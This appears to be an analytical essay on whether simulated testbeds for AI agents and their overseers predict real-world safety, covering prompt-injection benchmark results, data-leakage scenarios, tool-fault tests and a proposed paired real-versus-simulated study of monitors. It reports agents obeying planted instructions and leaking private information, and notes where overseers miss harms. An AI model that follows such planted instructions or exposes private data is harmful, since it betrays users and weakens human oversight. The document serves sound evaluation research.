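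In the AgentDojo column, three leading models followed planted instructions every time, yet they never did so on InjecAgent, which tests the same weakness. Li and colleagues attribute this to capable agents following every instruction they read. But they calculated the AgentDojo rate as one minus the benchmark's security score, and the same pattern would appear if they had misread whether a high score means secure or insecure. AgentDojo and ODCV-Bench disagree more strongly than any other two of the benchmarks, and correcting such a mistake would make them agree just as strongly. Somebody should check the raw runs before relying on the result.

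Differences between tasks could also be enough to explain why Li and colleagues found more unsafe behaviour in a containerised benchmark than in ToolEmu. Suppose agents fail 80% of tempting tasks and 10% of ordinary ones, whatever the environment. A benchmark in which a fifth of the tasks are tempting would have a failure rate of 24%, and one in which four-fifths are tempting would have a rate of 66%. Measuring the effect of fidelity requires the same agents, tasks and definition of harm in both environments.

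### One set of scenarios in two testbeds

In June 2026, the AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea published a test that ran the same scenarios in two testbeds. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, by Baek, Noh and colleagues, describes 12 office and personal tasks in which an agent could expose private information without any attacker. In one, the agent has to send a meeting summary to another company, and the notes mention that the agent's employer may sue that company. Each institute wrote six scenarios and built its own testbed. Both then ran all 12 scenarios ten times with each of three unnamed agents.

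"Fully safe" in the table means a run met every safety criterion that applied. "Untested" is the share of safety criteria that did not apply, usually because the agent never reached the relevant step.

| Scenarios | Agent | Fully safe, Singapore's testbed | Fully safe, Korea's testbed | Untested, Singapore's | Untested, Korea's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore's | A | 52% | 57% | 2% | 13% |
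| Singapore's | B | 100% | 98% | 0% | 6% |
| Singapore's | C | 55% | 48% | 2% | 6% |
| Korea's | A | 46% | 40% | 3% | 5% |
| Korea's | B | 60% | 53% | 2% | 9% |
| Korea's | C | 37% | 38% | 3% | 19% |

Baek and colleagues stress how much the scores varied between the testbeds, but the safety results look fairly reproducible. Each pair of safety scores differs by less than eight points, which chance could easily explain with at most 60 runs per score, and B was the safest agent every time. The ranking of A and C on Singapore's scenarios changed between testbeds, but their scores were close in both. Success at the whole job varied more. On Singapore's scenarios, B completed 58% of runs both correctly and safely in Singapore's testbed and 35% in Korea's.

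The untested criteria matter more for overseers. Every agent had a higher share of them in Korea's testbed. For C on Korea's scenarios, the share was 19% there and 3% in the other testbed, so an overseer tested in Korea's testbed would have had fewer chances to stop a leak on the same scenarios. A judge can also mistake an untested criterion for a passed one. In one run, the agent read only the titles of some reports and never opened the text containing the secrets. The model judging the run counted this as careful handling, but a human reviewer said the agent's care had not been tested.

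Agreement between two simulations doesn't show that either matches a real office. Both institutes used the same model to play the user and to judge the runs, so its mistakes could affect both sets of results. In a flight-booking task, an agent reported it couldn't find the reservation, and the simulated user replied with an invented confirmation number, flight times and price. An overseer that then approved a calendar entry for the flight would have relied on a booking that didn't exist.

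### Adding faults on purpose

Real tools time out, change their formats and have confusing names, while the tools in a testbed usually work. *AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such faults affect agents. It tested 21 models on 199 short tasks altered in 22 ways. Each alteration corresponds to a problem in a published study or in a bug report about real agent software.

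| What they altered | Example | Typical fall in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Text the agent reads | Typing errors in the request | Under 5 points |
| Choice of tools | A second tool with the same name | 10 to 20 points |
| Information about cost and speed | A costly tool with "Budget" in its name | About 40 points |
| Tool responses | The first call times out | About 30 points |

Most of the models were small, and none had more than 32 billion parameters, except possibly OpenAI's o4-mini, whose size is not public. Current agents may cope better, although larger models in this test weren't reliably more robust than smaller ones. The measured drops also overstate the effect on everyday work, because the faults in tool responses occurred in every affected run. If only 2% of first tool calls failed in real use, a 30-point drop would average about 0.6 points.

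In the timeout test, an agent gets full marks if it calls the correct tool again after the error. If that call was a payment, the retry may cause the kind of double payment that FinalityBench tests for, so an overseer should hesitate at a retry that the timeout test rewards. A testbed whose payment tool never times out would not contain this case.

Designers can add the same faults to their own testbed and see whether an overseer's score changes. If sensitivity is 90% both with and without timeouts, leaving timeouts out of the original test probably did little harm. If it falls to 60% with them, the designers need to find out how often timeouts occur in real use. They should also vary the language of the tasks. Liu and colleagues cite results in which GPT-5's error rate in tool calls rose from 13.5% with English requests to 28.5% with Chinese ones.

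### The weakest necessary evidence

A testbed may do well on some of these checks and lack evidence on others. Singh and colleagues state their weakest-evidence rule precisely enough to handle such a mixture. They grade the evidence as absent, weak, moderate or strong on each of 15 dimensions, such as how repeatable the test is and how well its results carry over to reality. For a claim *D* about real use, Rel(*D*) is the set of dimensions whose failure would by itself invalidate the claim, and *e*(*d*) is the grade on dimension *d*. The rule caps the support for the claim at the lowest of those grades:

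*L*(*D*) = min *e*(*d*), for *d* in Rel(*D*)

In one of their examples, an agent completes many tasks in WebArena, a set of self-hosted websites, and ToolSandbox, a set of simulated tools, and somebody concludes that it is safe to use with real accounts. The records of the runs can be strong evidence of what happened, and others can repeat the test. But if the test left out planted instructions and irreversible effects, it provides only weak evidence of how the agent would handle them. There is no evidence that permission controls would limit the agent on a real account, so the claim as a whole is unsupported. The test still supports the narrower claim that the agent completes these tasks with the simulated tools.

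Under this rule, further work raises the grade only if it addresses the weak point. Running twice as many tasks in WebArena would not raise the grade, because the number of tasks was not the weak point. Likewise, if nobody has compared a testbed with a firm's real payments, writing better checks would not raise the grade of a claim that an overseer catches 90% of the firm's harmful payments.

The minimum grade doesn't show how many dimensions are weak, so a claim with one weak dimension gets the same grade as a claim with fifteen. Singh and colleagues therefore keep the full list of grades beside it. They also warn that the result is not a probability of safety, and that strong grades on every dimension would not prove a claim. People still have to choose the necessary dimensions and assign the grades, and a developer with a product to sell may do both too leniently.

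A separate safeguard can change which evidence is needed. If a firm's bank refuses every payment above $500, the claim that no single payment will lose more than $500 depends on the bank's limit, not on the overseer. The firm then has to test the limit and make sure it doesn't share the overseer's weakness, as it would if both relied on the amount in the agent's message instead of the amount in the payment itself.

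### A paired study for overseers

The missing comparison could follow an example from robotics. Singh and colleagues describe SIMPLER, which runs the same robot controllers on matching real and simulated tasks and checks whether they rank in the same order on both. A study of overseers could similarly pair individual real actions with matching simulated ones.

Researchers would start with a random sample of actions that an agent proposed during ordinary work at a firm. For each action, they would rebuild the firm's records in the testbed as they stood when the agent proposed it, including the earlier steps of the task. They would then run the action in the testbed and, separately, in the real setting. How they run it in the real setting would have to depend on the risk, because nobody should let a fraudulent transfer go through for the sake of a study.

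| Kind of action | Real side of the pair | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Reading files, writing drafts | Ordinary execution | Little |
| Payments, deletions | Shadow execution on a current copy of the firm's systems, with no outside connections | How banks and other outsiders would respond |
| Actions the firm has already taken | Its records, plus an audit some months later | Harm that nobody discovered |

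When real harms are rare, researchers can add invented ones, such as a forged invoice, to both the testbed and the shadow copy. They should report results for the invented harms separately, because these may be easier to spot than real ones.

Overseers judge each action twice, once with the information the testbed provides and once with the information they would have at the firm. A language model can judge both versions because it can start afresh each time, but people would remember the action, so different people, assigned at random, should judge the two versions. Auditors who have seen neither the verdicts nor the testbed's labels use the evidence from the firm to decide which actions were harmful.

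This gives three measures of sensitivity for each overseer. The numbers are invented. The last two columns both cover the 200 actions that the auditors found harmful.

| | Testbed's information and labels | Testbed's information, auditors' labels | Firm's information, auditors' labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overseer A | 92% | 90% | 80% |
| Overseer B | 88% | 86% | 84% |

The columns separate two causes of the gap, as the split between context and environment error does. A's gap is 12 points. Wrong labels account for two of them, and the other ten arise because the testbed gives A information that it wouldn't have at the firm, perhaps a tidy payment history. B's gap is 4 points. This eight-point difference is larger than A's four-point lead in the testbed, so B is the better overseer in real use.

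Pairing also makes the estimate more precise. Suppose A flags 22 of the 200 harmful actions only with the testbed's information and 2 only with the firm's. Its sensitivity falls by ten points, with a margin of error of about 4.6 points. With two separate samples of 200 harmful actions, the margin would be about 6.9 points, and each sample would need more than twice as many actions to match the paired margin.

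Checking a ranking takes more data than checking a single gap. If A and B disagree on 20 of the 200 harmful actions at the firm, B's lead of four percentage points has a margin of error of slightly more than four points, so it could be due to chance. Matching rankings are also weaker evidence when there are few overseers, because two random rankings of three overseers match one time in six, compared with one time in 720 for six overseers.

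Comparing single actions leaves out what happens after the overseer refuses one, when the agent may try another approach. Researchers can study this by letting some tasks continue in both the testbed and the shadow copy, but the two runs will soon contain different actions. Researchers can then compare only totals, such as the number of harmful payments that got through.

The simulated and real data should also cover the same weeks. Williams and colleagues found that a typical misbehaviour rate varied more within one model's release than from one release to the next, partly because OpenAI kept adjusting the system. A firm that compares January's simulation with June's payments could mistake such a change for a fault in its testbed. The firm would also need to repeat at least part of its study whenever it replaces the agent, changes the payment software or gives the overseer different information.
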